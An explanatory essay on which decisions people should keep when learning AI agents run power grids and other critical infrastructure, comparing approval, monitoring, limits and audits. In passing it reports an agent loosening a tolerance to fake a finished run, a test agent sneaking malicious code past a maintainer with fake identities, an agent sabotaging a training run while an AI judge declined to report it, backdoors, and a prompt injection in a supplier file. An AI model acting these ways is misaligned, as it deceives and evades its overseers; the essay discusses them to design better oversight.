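# Human control over learning AI agents in high-stakes work: which decisions people should keep

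## What learning agents are and the ways people can oversee them

Learning agents are computer systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal, and that learn their behaviour from data or experience rather than following rules a programmer wrote. Operators of power grids, water works and hospitals have begun to use them, and so have military commands and cyber-defence teams. Much of this is critical infrastructure, meaning systems a society depends on, so a bad decision can affect many people before anyone corrects it. The debate over human control concerns which decisions people should keep, how they can supervise the ones they hand over, and how much that supervision slows the work. It predates modern AI; engineers in the 1970s were already asking how a person should share control of a remote machine with a computer. Learning makes the problem harder because nobody wrote the rule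 the machine will follow in a given case, and that rule may later change.

People who debate human control often confuse three separate things: authority (whether a person may make the decision), ability (whether that person can decide well in the time available) and accountability (who must explain the result and bear the consequences). For example, a hospital may give a radiologist full authority to overrule a scan-reading program but too little time to look at the scan, and still hold the radiologist accountable when a patient is harmed.

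### Agents, and what "learning" can mean

A program that reads a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand and switches a power line is an agent, because it acts on the forecast instead of leaving that to a person. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with partners in the US and six other countries, describes agents in much the same way, as systems that process data, make decisions and start actions by themselves. In the guidance, operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps and turbines, as distinct from office IT.

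A system can act without a person and still not be a learning agent. Utilities, for example, automate control with ladder logic, a style of programming for industrial controllers in which an engineer writes each rule. When utilities do use learning systems, according to CISA, small predictive models run close to the equipment, while large language models, which produce text in response to text, are mostly used in the business offices.

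A learning agent's settings (the numbers that training adjusted, plus any memory it keeps) and the situation it faces determine what it does at a given moment. A safety test tries one version of the settings on a sample of situations. How well the result still applies a year later depends on which of the two has changed.

Engineers train and test a frozen agent and then stop changing it, so the system in service is the one they tested. But the conditions it works in can change. As households buy electric cars and install solar panels, the flows on the grid stop resembling those in the test. CISA calls the resulting loss of accuracy "drift". Passing the test remains good evidence of how the agent will perform in similar conditions, but that evidence weakens as conditions diverge from the test. Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different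 responses, and a single successful run is weak evidence even about the situation it covered.

Regular retraining on recent data, say every quarter, counters drift, but it also replaces the model that passed the test. The new version may do better on average but worse on some rare fault that the old one handled, so each release needs its own test. Fresh data also bring a security risk. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, point out that attackers can poison data or plant a backdoor so that the model appears to work normally until a trigger arrives. A test that doesn't include the trigger will miss the attack.

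An agent that learns in operation keeps changing after deployment, through further training, stored memory or feedback. No release date marks when to test it again, and two copies that passed the same test can behave differently a month later because they encountered different events. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, distinguishes in its AI safety roadmap between "learned" AI, which stays static in use, and "learning" AI, which keeps adapting, and asks for a separate method of safety assurance for each. Urban Air Mobility News reports that the FAA thinks the assurance for learned AI can take place during design and validation. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the FAA's concern that learning AI "may adapt in a manner that degrades performance" and so weaken its initial safety profile.

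*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that systems which keep learning from people's feedback are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings, and that deployed decision systems run on models whose training is over. This leaves out memory. An agent built on a language model can have fixed weights and still write notes during one task that shape what it does in the next. A buyer who asks only whether the model is still training will miss this kind of learning.

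### Stages of a task and levels of automation

The stages of a task can be automated to different degrees, so asking whether the whole task is automated is usually too coarse a question. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. On a power grid, for example, sensors report the temperature of a line, software works out that the line will overload in ten minutes, a person or a program chooses one of several ways to reroute the power, and switches open and close. An operator can automate the sensing completely and the choice hardly at all. The paper offers the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far, and warns that automation changes what people do as well as taking work off them.

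Each stage can be automated to different degrees. The best-known scale goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study of underwater vehicles that people steer remotely. One of its main subjects was supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine over short stretches while a person watches and occasionally steps in. The table paraphrases the ten levels of a later version of the scale, which *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) reproduces.

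| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
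| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most for oversight because at level 6 the action goes ahead if a distracted supervisor does nothing, instead of waiting as it would at level 5.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, uses fewer levels. Level 1 covers applications that assist people, and Level 2 covers systems that take decisions automatically under human oversight. A proposed update to its guidance would add a Level 3 for operations where the human user may be remote or absent.

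Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, treats automation and human control as separate dimensions and holds that a designer can push both high, whereas any such ladder suggests that each gain in automation reduces human control. For example, a protective switch on a power line is highly automated because it trips faster than anyone could react, yet people keep a fair amount of control over it because engineers chose the threshold and can change it. The ladder is still useful for describing who does what in a single action, but it is a poor guide to who shaped the action beforehand.

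### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four ways of combining people with AI in critical infrastructure, using terms that are close to standard. With a human in the loop, the agent cannot act until a person approves the action. With a human on the loop, the agent acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or override it. With humans in command, the agent acts within goals and limits that people set, and follows their rules for when it must refer a matter to them. With full automation, no person takes part in routine operation, though safety constraints and a fallback should still be in place.

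Level 5 on the ten-step scale is a human in the loop, and level 6 is a human on the loop. Level 7 is a borderline case, since a person who hears of an action afterwards can at best undo it or stop the next one. Human in command does not fit on the scale, and it can be combined with the other modes. For example, a fully automatic switch can run within limits chosen by the people in command. Sharma and Pursiainen likewise expect one infrastructure to run several modes at once, or to change between them, depending on the function.

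Usage outside such papers is looser. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) says that many systems sold as "human in the loop" are really "AI in the loop", because people make the decisions and the software supplies information or advice. The paper reserves the older phrase for systems in which the AI makes most routine decisions and people handle exceptions and high-risk cases. Two vendors can therefore both advertise a "human in the loop" even if one leaves every decision to a person and the other's system makes most decisions without a person seeing them.

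Wilson and colleagues object to applying the loop metaphor to deployed decision systems. They argue that in robot control the loop was a real circuit that carried information from the sensors to a controller and commands back to the motors, and a person could be part of it. Being "kept in the loop" by a colleague means only hearing about things. Because the phrase has both senses, a company can use it to imply safety without showing that the person has any effect, which Wilson and colleagues call humanwashing. They accept that people also form a genuine loop when they correct a model's answers to improve it, but that loop is part of training and is not designed as oversight. The complaint is fair, but the terms are too well established to disappear, and they are useful as long as whoever uses them also states what the system does when the person stays silent.

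### The decisions of an electricity operator

An operational decision is a single action within goals and limits that already exist. A strategic decision sets goals, limits, priorities or acceptable risk for many later actions. Imagine a company that runs the high-voltage grid of one region. Some of its decisions, by the time available for each:

| Decision | Time available | Kind |
|---|---|---|
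| Damping a disturbance before it spreads | Milliseconds | Operational |
| Rerouting power around an overloaded line | Minutes | Operational |
| Restoring service after a blackout | Hours | Operational, within an order of priority |
| Ranking weaknesses for repair | Weeks | Mostly strategic |
| Setting the acceptable risk of a blackout | Years | Strategic |

For the decisions at the top of the table, the time available largely determines how people can oversee them. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing a grid within milliseconds, where people are physically too slow to act and so cannot approve each action. But someone chose the threshold at which the controller cuts off a district to save the rest, and that choice is strategic even though it takes effect in milliseconds. Similarly, when power is being restored, reconnecting a given substation is an operational decision, while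 ranking the hospital ahead of the steelworks is a strategic one.

Vulnerability assessment means finding weaknesses in a system, judging how serious they are and, finally, ranking them for repair. Finding them can be largely mechanical. Ranking them means comparing, for instance, an outdated controller at a substation with a stolen password for the billing system, and the comparison depends on what the company most wants to protect. Any one repair is an operational matter, but the ranking determines which weaknesses go unrepaired for months.

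Strategic decisions sometimes have to be made quickly. In a severe cyberattack, the company may have an hour to choose which towns lose power. Sharma and Pursiainen put crises of this kind under human command because the trade-offs call for political, legal and ethical accountability. Strategy can also change without anyone meeting to decide it. Suppose a learning agent is rewarded for keeping operating costs low and gradually runs the lines closer to their limits. Each action is a permitted operational one, but together they raise the risk of a blackout above what the board agreed to.

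### What an overseer needs

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as people deliberately monitoring an AI system and intervening when necessary, and measures its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Putting someone in front of a screen does not achieve this by itself. According to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), an effective overseer needs the power to make a difference, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. In practice, an overseer needs information, power to act, competence and time.

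An engineer who supervises the rerouting agent in the control room can lack information for several reasons, which Gaube and colleagues separate: the warning sign may never reach the screen, or the engineer may miss it or misread it. An engineer who can only observe has no power. Others may have only what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to matter, such as pressing a stop button that does not work or taking actions that others in the workplace ignore by default. Even a working button is of little use if stopping the agent leaves an overloaded line and no manual plan. Competence includes knowing the grid and how this particular agent goes wrong.

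Both groups' accounts can include time, though neither lists it separately. Gaube and colleagues note that a short gap between the first sign of trouble and the failure limits what anyone can do, and CISA urges caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators know of them. Long stretches with little to do can also weaken oversight. Sterz and colleagues describe an overseer of self-driving vehicles whose work is so dull that an ordinary person's mind cannot help wandering, and they count this as a loss of self-control, whatever the person's skill or good will. Incentives can also weaken an overseer's intention to do the job well. Gaube and colleagues observe that an employer that rewards quick acceptance of the machine's output is rewarding people for not checking it carefully.

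Sterz and colleagues argue that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough to make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also has the right intentions. By the same reasoning, the moral case for blaming an engineer who has three seconds to veto an action and a display they can't read is weak, even though the engineer has authority on paper and an inquiry may well name them. Gaube and colleagues warn against this arrangement, in which people carry responsibility for harm without the means to prevent it.

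People can oversee an agent even when it acts too quickly for them to intervene. Gaube and colleagues describe three layers of oversight. In the real-time layer, someone corrects or halts single outputs. In the systemic layer, developers look for patterns across many cases and retrain or redesign the system. In the compliance layer, officers enforce rules and contracts. Although the engineer in the control room cannot halt a damping action halfway through, a colleague who reads a month of the controller's records can still change its limits before the next action.

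## Arguments for and against keeping a decision with people

People can shape a decision without making it, as when an engineer tightens a controller's limits. The dispute is about which decisions they should still make themselves. One old approach is to ask whether people or machines do the job better. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts compared the two, and engineers came to call such comparisons MABA-MABA lists, after "men are better at" and "machines are better at". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) recounts that Fitts wanted people to perform more reliably, like the machines he compared them with, and that his main remedies were training, design and automation.

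On a power grid, a list of this kind might assign fast calculation to the machine and unusual faults to the engineers. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object that this assumes a machine can take over one piece of work and leave the rest unchanged. They argue that automation forces people to adapt their skills and routines, so designers should ask how people and machines can work together. For example, engineers may be good at unusual faults partly because they deal with ordinary ones every day. If an agent takes over the ordinary faults, the engineers get less practice, and after a few years the list may overstate their skill. It may also be wrong about the agent, since each retraining can change what the agent does well.

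Comparing the abilities of people and agents is still worthwhile if designers compare whole ways of dividing the work, including the skills people will lose, and repeat the comparison as the agent changes. *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) takes roughly this view, treating the division of work as a choice among alternatives with different trade-offs in job design and trust.

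Ability is only one reason to let someone decide. Voters elect a council even though a panel of experts might choose better policies. Some arguments for human control depend on people making better decisions than the agent, so they would fail if the agent became good enough. Others are about who is entitled to decide or who must answer for the result, and these apply however good the agent becomes.

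### Severity, reversibility and time

The worse the harm a decision could cause, the more checking it warrants, and human approval is one kind of check among several. Severity is also the most intuitive reason to keep a decision with a person, but it doesn't show whether a person would make fewer mistakes than an agent. If an agent disconnects failing lines correctly more often than an engineer would, high stakes are a reason to let the agent decide. Sometimes no qualified person is available. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) discusses a program that looks for lung cancer cells in places without an experienced pathologist. A wrong result could be grave, but for some of those patients the alternative may be no diagnosis at all.

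Reversibility matters because people can correct a reversible action once they see its results. An engineer can reopen a switch, but a water company can't recall contaminated water that households have already drunk. But someone has to notice the mistake first. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) therefore treats the chance of noticing a failure as a separate criterion, alongside possible harm, uncertainty and ease of reversal. The paper's main example is an agent that has to rescue a failing physics simulation. The agent could make the run finish by loosening the tolerance that determines when a result counts as settled. Restoring the tolerance is easy, but people have little reason to check a run that finished, and by the time someone does, the flawed result may be part of the research.

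Waiting for approval can also cause irreversible harm, as when a transformer burns out while an agent waits for permission to disconnect it. A fair test of whether to require approval therefore compares the harm from a wrong action with the harm from a late one.

Having enough time makes it possible for a person to decide, but is not a reason to leave the decision with them. Matthias thinks supervision is impossible when the machine has better information than its supervisor, or when it handles too many variables too quickly. This is often true of a particular control room, but designers partly choose how much time there is. If a company installs batteries that can supply a district for ten minutes, its engineers have ten minutes to think. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay on military command published by the US National Defense University, observe that friction used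 to force commanders to pause and reflect, and that AI reduces it. Restoring some of that friction costs money or slows the work, and whether it is worthwhile depends on how many errors people would catch.

### Conflicting values and the right to decide

Some decisions depend on what people value, so more data won't settle them. The makers of the lung-cancer program made it very unlikely to miss a cancer but accepted more false alarms, which can cost patients money and cause them great distress. A learning system can estimate how many patients each threshold would harm through missed cancers and through false alarms, but those estimates don't determine how many false alarms are worth accepting to catch one cancer.

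When values conflict, an agent could infer from people's past choices how much weight to give each value, and it might apply those weights more consistently than a tired official. But people would still have supplied the weights, perhaps years ago and based on priorities they have since dropped. A conflict between values is therefore a good reason for people to set and revisit the weights, but a weaker reason for them to make every decision that uses those weights.

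The need for a legitimate decision-maker doesn't depend on who decides better. Residents who lose power in a planned blackout can reasonably ask who had the right to impose it. An agent doesn't gain that right by having a good record. A regulator acting under law has it even if its forecasts are mediocre, and residents can challenge the regulator in court or vote out the government behind it.

A decision is legitimate when the right body makes it through an accepted procedure. People often misapply this criterion by treating any human as legitimate, but a contractor on the night shift has no more mandate than the software to decide which towns get priority. The right body may also delegate. For example, a regulator can let protective switches cut off customers automatically, as long as it can see how they are working and withdraw the permission.

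### Routine work, crises and events without precedent

Sharma and Pursiainen combine several of these criteria in their scheme for infrastructure. They assign millisecond balancing to full automation and crises to human command. Between these, they want a human on the loop for predictive maintenance and steady operation, in case the system misreads a physical anomaly. They want a human in the loop for restoring or reconfiguring a service, because an error could do major physical, social or environmental harm. The table shows how they apply these modes to robots and other machines that act in the physical world.

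| Sector | Usual mode | When more is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | On the loop or in the loop | In command during large outages or an escalating crisis |
| Transport | On the loop | In the loop or in command in emergencies |
| Water and digital infrastructure | On the loop | In the loop where safety or continuity of service is at risk |
| Health | In the loop | In command for strategic and ethically sensitive decisions |
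| Food and farming | On the loop | In the loop where safety, the environment or supply is at risk |
| Space and other harsh environments | Full automation or on the loop | In command for strategic choices about the mission |

Health is the only sector where Sharma and Pursiainen make human approval the default. They list life-critical errors, overloaded staff and problems of accountability among the sector's main vulnerabilities. Their scheme is a reasoned proposal that draws on standards and earlier research, and they don't test the modes against each other. They also leave open how bad an outage must be before people take command, and setting that threshold for a real grid is a strategic decision.

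Sharma and Pursiainen argue for human command in a crisis largely because crises can be new. AI learns from past data, so it copes with the ordinary variation in them. Some crises fall outside the data because nobody imagined them, and some make sense only afterwards, if at all. A system that has no adequate rule for a situation may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. The problem is worse in infrastructure because its parts depend closely on each other. A small failure can have disproportionately large effects, and it often spreads to other sectors through electricity and communications networks. They conclude that fully automated decisions may become unpredictable in a crisis unless people oversee them.

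One objection to keeping decisions with people is that they also do badly in a crisis, which Sharma and Pursiainen partly accept. They write that stress, information overload and bias degrade human decisions, that attention narrows, and that people tolerate complexity less well. AI can add to the overload by sending operators a stream of alerts. They still think people are better at interpreting context, making moral judgements and seeing a problem in a new way, and they recommend exercises and simulation training to prepare operators better.

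The novelty argument is probably stronger for a small predictive model trained on one grid's history than for a large language model, whose much broader training may help it reason about a fault that the grid has never had. Engineers also learned from the past, and the argument doesn't show that they would handle the same unprecedented event better than the agent. Settling this would take a direct comparison. The moral half of the argument is stronger, because a crisis forces someone to choose who loses power or water, and that choice needs a legitimate decision-maker whether or not the event is new.

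The handover also depends on recognising a novel event in time. If the agent triggers the handover, it will carry on when it mistakes an unprecedented event for an ordinary one. A simpler trigger outside the agent, such as the loss of three major lines within an hour, would avoid this. Even then, the people taking over may not have been following the situation.

### Who is responsible for a learning machine

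A separate reason to keep a decision with people is that someone should answer for it if something goes wrong. Matthias argues that learning machines undermine this accountability. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose among suitable alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual determines who had control. The manufacturer specifies what the machine will do, and an operator who uses it on those terms accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something outside the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

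This arrangement fails when a machine learns in operation, because the manufacturer can't specify what it will do in each case. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. Nobody commanded this, and the manufacturer couldn't have predicted it. The manufacturer may even have a proof that the system will eventually minimise overall waiting time, but the system learns partly by making mistakes. Since people can't always supervise such machines, and society won't give them up, Matthias concludes that we face a "responsibility gap", meaning harm for which we can't justly hold anyone responsible.

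The fact that nobody could predict an error doesn't seem to show that nobody had enough control. The owner of the tower can know that the lifts will strand some passengers without knowing which ones. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge because it doesn't rule out a particular error. But we still hold a haulage company responsible for its lorries' brakes and its drivers' hours, even though it can't predict which lorries will crash. Matthias also accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising the dangers. The remaining gap is mostly in blame for the single error. Someone can still have a duty to explain why the machine was in service and to pay for the damage. The gap is probably also smaller for a frozen agent, because its makers at least tested the same system that later acted.

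In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define the control people need to remain responsible for what such systems do. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where campaigners demanded that people remain in control of the use of lethal force and morally responsible for it. The paper gives two necessary conditions for this control, tracking and tracing.

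Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and facts, so that it would act differently if those were different. The paper illustrates a failure of tracking with a classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It did well only because most of the wolves stood in snow, so it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf. A grid agent could fail in the same way. Suppose it always keeps the hospital's district connected, but only because that district uses the most electricity. The flaw would go unnoticed until a new factory made another district the largest user and the agent protected that one instead.

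Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and that the same person understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a weapon whose programmers know its limits but think responsibility lies with the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody intends any misuse. If the agent learns in operation, the gap could also open later, as the system changes and the responsible person's understanding of it becomes outdated.

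Neither condition requires a person to be close to the action. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think control can in principle work at a distance, through technology and through procedures that a commander follows before deployment, though they doubt that commanders now understand the systems well enough. Control doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A commander who knowingly carries out an unlawful attack with a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war satisfies both conditions and is clearly culpable.

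This account leaves open whose reasons the system should track, which is the hardest part of applying it to infrastructure. An agent that cuts off the customers who are cheapest to compensate may track the company's reasons perfectly and ignore the residents'. Someone with the authority to choose between them has to do so before an engineer can check whether the agent meets the tracking condition.

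### What a signature adds

A common response to the responsibility gap is to have a named person approve each important action. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can then take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

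One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made it worse by shutting off pumps, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for a crucial water level, and managers had chosen to keep the reactor running despite a pipe that had clogged for weeks. Elish argues that attention to the operators hid other people's part in the accident, not that the operators did nothing wrong. Operators don't always get the blame. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. By then, investigators had spent months on the causes, and the technicians could hardly have seen the fault. Elish's cases show how misplaced blame can arise, mainly in media coverage and public opinion, but not how often it does.

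So a signature closes the gap only if the person who signs could have decided differently, with good grounds. Otherwise it gives an inquiry a name and draws attention away from whoever designed the screen, set the workload or bought the agent. Signatures may not be worth much in practice. *Approval is not oversight* (2026), an article by the software vendor Unless, cites figures from the AI company Anthropic showing that users approved 97% of its coding agent's requests, and that human review caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, compared with 89% for an automated check.

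Human review does sometimes work, however. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. An agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. A human reviewer caught the attempt. Neely, who advises companies on AI governance, concludes that approvers need independent information about an action and shouldn't have to rely on the agent's account of it.

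Another reason to involve a person, according to DeBardeleben, is that people can be deterred. A scientist tempted to hide a failed check knows that it could end their career, and this affects the decision beforehand. An agent has no career, and although engineers can retrain it or switch it off, DeBardeleben thinks this changes the tool without giving it anything to lose when it acts. Fining the company isn't enough by itself, because the threat of a fine affects the agent only if the company adds controls before the agent acts. This is a fair argument for having someone accountable close to dangerous actions. But deterrence works only on people who can tell a good action from a bad one. A signer who can't may approve everything, or refuse everything to be safe.

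### Limits and audits instead of approvals

Many people who work with fast agents think that approving individual actions is the wrong kind of control. Steve Tidwell, a threat-management director in aerospace and defence, argues in *The Authority Gap*, an opinion article in Security Management, that a person reviewing an agent that processes thousands of data points per second can only rubber-stamp its work. He says the reviewer slows the work and gives the company a false sense of security. In his view, a safety strategy has already failed if it depends on a person spotting a 0.05 mm deviation in a 10,000-line log.

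An engineer who has to approve 2,000 actions in an eight-hour shift has about 14 seconds for each, if they take no breaks. With ten times as many actions, that falls to less than a second and a half. If the engineer spends the shift improving the agent's limits instead, the work applies to every action the agent takes, including those at night. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* gives the example of an agent that finds a misconfigured network policy at 2 a.m., checks that the repair is within its limits, and makes it. Waking someone to approve the repair would prolong the fault and might add little.

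Replacing approvals requires limits that the agent can't change and records that people read. DeBardeleben recommends narrow permissions, a test environment for proposed changes, logs that nobody can alter, and ways to undo actions and stop the agent from outside. The agent should also refuse to act when its authorisation is unclear. Auditors then review long runs of actions, where they can find problems that approvals miss. For example, an agent might widen its own access in twenty small steps, each of which a reviewer would reasonably approve.

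This argument is strong for most routine operational decisions but weaker where an audit would come too late. Tidwell's own example is an agent that controls the melting of titanium for aircraft parts. An attacker hides instructions in a supplier's file that cause the agent to alter the cooling rate slightly. The metal passes ordinary inspection but may fail in flight. If an audit finds the change only after the parts are in the air, the best chance to prevent a failure has passed. Limits have a related weakness, since they cover only the dangers that someone thought of.

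Having a second AI do the checks helps if its weaknesses differ from those of the first. DeBardeleben cites simulated experiments by Anthropic in which a research agent sabotaged a training run it objected to, and an AI judge that shared the objection declined to report the sabotage. Two copies of the same model may therefore give much less protection than two independent checkers would.

Critics of approval would still keep some of it. Under Tidwell's plan, a person approves every recommendation while an agent is new. When an established agent tries something unusual, a supervisor must confirm that it has the authority. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, thinks approvals are useful early on because people learn what the system does by reading every output. Problems arise later, when approving has become routine. Annett and Giordano want mandatory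 checkpoints at set levels of escalation. It seems sensible to reserve approvals for actions that have severe consequences, are hard to undo and are slow enough for a person to examine, and to keep approvals few enough that each gets proper attention.

### Strategic choices inside thresholds and objectives

Deciding how much blackout risk to accept meets almost every criterion for keeping a decision with people. The harm can be severe, households and shareholders want different things, and those affected are entitled to know who decided. People also have months to decide, so a need for speed doesn't justify delegation. An agent can still help by estimating what each level of risk would cost. The agent, or the engineer who configures it, is more likely to end up making the choice as part of a technical setting than because someone openly proposed it.

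Choosing to minimise an average is an example. Suppose a storm cuts power to 100 districts of equal size, and an agent has two plans for restoring it. The first reconnects 95 districts after one hour and the five remote ones after 20 hours, an average of 1.95 hours. The second reconnects every district after two and a half hours. An agent that minimises the average wait will choose the first plan, while one that minimises the longest wait will choose the second. Whoever set the average as the objective decided how to treat the remote districts, perhaps without noticing. A similar choice may have stranded the executive in Matthias's example.

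Setting a threshold can likewise be a strategic decision. How hot a power line may get is largely an engineering question, but raising the limit also trades reliability for money, because the company can postpone building a new line if it accepts a higher risk of failure. An agent that saves money by running lines ever closer to their limits could run them hotter still if it were allowed to raise the limits, much as DeBardeleben's simulation agent could finish its run by loosening a tolerance.

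One practical test is whether changing a setting would change how much risk people face or who bears it. If it would, the body with authority over that risk should choose the setting, or at least the range within which the agent may adjust it. The same test applies to the weights an agent uses to rank weaknesses for repair. A company can't bring thousands of parameters to its board, so engineers will have to group them and explain in plain terms what each group does. Without that explanation, the board would be approving ranges it doesn't understand, which wouldn't give it control over the risk.

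Keeping the final choice with people may not be enough if the agent prepares the options. Annett and Giordano report that early military systems for analysing intelligence have already narrowed the options before people review them. If a board receives three restoration plans that all minimise the average wait, it has lost the most important choice, which is what objective the plans should serve. The board should be able to ask for plans built on a different objective.

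Someone must also be accountable for the result. RSIS's *Who's Accountable When AI Agents Go Rogue?* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, argues that operators of critical infrastructure should retain control of their agents, and calls for boards, security chiefs and regulators to share accountability. Sharing accountability makes sense because each of them controls a different part of the system. But it can also recreate the situation of the programmers and commanders, in which each group assumes that another has the relevant knowledge or duty. For each important objective and threshold, the company could name one person who understands what it does and knows that they are accountable for it.

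## Calculating when human review is worth its delay

Whether a person should have to approve certain actions depends partly on how often the agent is wrong, how many of its mistakes a reviewer would catch, and how much is lost by waiting. Even rough estimates of these can show whether requiring approval for a given kind of action is worthwhile. They can't determine who is entitled to decide, and they leave out the value of having someone accountable for the result.

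### A rule for one kind of action

Suppose an agent proposes an action and waits while an engineer checks it. The check prevents a loss only if the action is wrong and the engineer notices. The company pays for the engineer's time and for the delay in every case, and it also loses money when the engineer blocks a good action. On average, review pays when:

chance of error × share of errors caught × loss per error > labour cost + delay cost + cost of good actions wrongly blocked

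The figures in this example are assumed. The agent is wrong in 1% of cases, the engineer catches 60% of the errors, and each missed error costs $2 million. Each check costs $50 in engineer time and takes ten minutes, and each minute of delay costs $500. The engineer also blocks 5% of good actions, at a cost of $10,000 each.

| Item | Calculation | Average per action |
|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | 1% × 60% × $2 million | $12,000 |
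| Labour | Fixed | $50 |
| Delay | 10 minutes × $500 | $5,000 |
| Good actions blocked | 99% × 5% × $10,000 | $495 |
| Total cost of review | | $5,545 |

Review leaves this company $6,455 better off per action. Delay makes up 90% of the cost and the engineer's pay about 1%, so cheaper reviewers would make almost no difference.

If the engineer catches only 20% of errors, review prevents $4,000 of losses per action but still costs $5,545, so it is no longer worthwhile. The break-even catch rate is about 28%, and experiments are needed to find out whether real supervisors exceed it. Anthropic's figure of 13.6% for human review of dangerous commands is well below that rate, though delaying a coding agent usually costs much less than delaying a grid controller.

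Review also costs more than it saves if each minute of delay costs $2,000, which raises the total cost to $20,545 even though the engineer is as good as before. A better agent can have the same effect. With the other figures unchanged, review breaks even at an agent error rate of about 0.46%, so an upgrade that cuts errors from 1% to 0.4% would make the approval step a net cost.

The rule also roughly indicates how thorough a review should be. Each percentage point of catch rate is worth $200 per action, so at $500 a minute, an extra minute of checking has to raise the catch rate by at least 2.5 points to be worthwhile.

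### Queues and overloaded reviewers

Actions may also have to wait until the reviewer is free. Suppose one engineer can check an average of six actions an hour, and both the arrivals and the checking times vary at random. If three requests arrive per hour, the average delay, including the check, is 20 minutes by a standard queueing formula. If five arrive per hour, the average delay is an hour. At $500 a minute, that delay costs $30,000 per action, more than twice what the review is worth, even though the engineer is idle for an average of ten minutes an hour.

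*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents can produce more work. It also describes skimming as a rational choice, even for a reviewer who means to be careful, when a missed defect seems remote. The reviewer does the work of a thorough check, but the company bears most of the $2 million loss, so the catch rate depends partly on what the reviewer stands to gain.

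More requests can also lower the catch rate by tiring the reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this with 125 actions by a coding agent. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. When the limit was 25 reviews, 57% of dangerous actions got through if the reviewer checked every action, compared with 42% if the reviewer checked only the 64% of actions that looked riskiest.

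As Turan acknowledges, this result follows from an assumed fatigue curve, not one measured in real people. The simulation still shows that a review that looks worthwhile by itself may use up attention the reviewer needs for a more dangerous action later in the shift, and the simple rule doesn't account for this.

### Deciding before the action

When delay costs $2,000 a minute, the company loses $8,545 on each review, even though the engineer's judgement prevents $12,000 of losses. The loss comes from keeping the action waiting during the review. Engineers can provide some of the same benefit without that delay by deciding in advance what the agent may do.

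Suppose people spend $20,000 worth of working time setting limits that then apply to 1,000 actions, or $20 per action. Limits can't take account of every circumstance, so suppose they stop only 30% of errors and block the same 5% of good actions. The limits then prevent $6,000 of losses per action at a cost of $515, leaving the company $5,485 better off per action however expensive delay is. Individual review is slightly better when delay costs $500 a minute, but the limits are clearly better at $2,000 a minute.

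Moving the decision earlier is less sure to fix a low catch rate. An engineer who can't recognise a dangerous action after studying it for ten minutes may not be able to write a limit that excludes it. In that case the company probably needs to give the reviewer better information or use a different check.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also favours having people make decisions at defined points rather than approve every action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) would add reviews when an agent behaves unusually or its costs mount.

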